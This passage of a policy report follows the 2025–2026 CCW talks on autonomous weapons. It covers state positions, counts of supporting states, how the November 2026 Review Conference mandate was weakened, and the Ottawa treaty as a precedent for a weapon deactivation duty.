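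Russia went further, telling the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It had also objected in the GGE to the words "it is prohibited" in one paragraph and to "must" in a paragraph on investigating incidents, where it regarded the word as interference in countries' internal affairs.

Türkiye called the GGE's elements a significant achievement but opposes a treaty based on them. It also did not want anything in the report to require countries to share source code or training data. Without that access, a duty to make weapons capable of being deactivated would be hard to verify, because outsiders could not examine the software that is supposed to carry out the command.

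Support for negotiations had grown. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft ready to negotiate from. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the total above 70. During the Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 in favour of binding rules. These are campaigners' counts, and some states that favour binding rules may not accept this particular text.

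### The mandate of 21 November 2026

The Review Conference, a meeting of all CCW parties held about every five years, had to decide what to do with the GGE's elements. Løvold (2026) described how the wording changed over the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. His newsletter supports new legal rules, and most of the bargaining took place behind closed doors.

| Stage | Proposed task |
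|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority had backed the first version, according to Løvold, and a dozen states had supported a one-year deadline. Russia reportedly refused the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and delegates said informally that its team had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold says the United States also gradually weakened the text, but he attributes the final refusals to Russia.

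The parties did not rule out a treaty. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be legally binding. A deactivation duty would become law under the CCW only if governments agreed by consensus on its wording and on giving it legal force. Each CCW member would be bound only after separately accepting the new protocol.

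Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Many governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997. They thought the failure limits of Amended Protocol II were too weak, so they agreed in Ottawa on a separate treaty, which did not need consensus in the CCW. It bans anti-personnel mines completely, including those that destroy themselves. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW could require a working abort command much sooner than one inside it, but it would probably not bind the countries that build the most drones.
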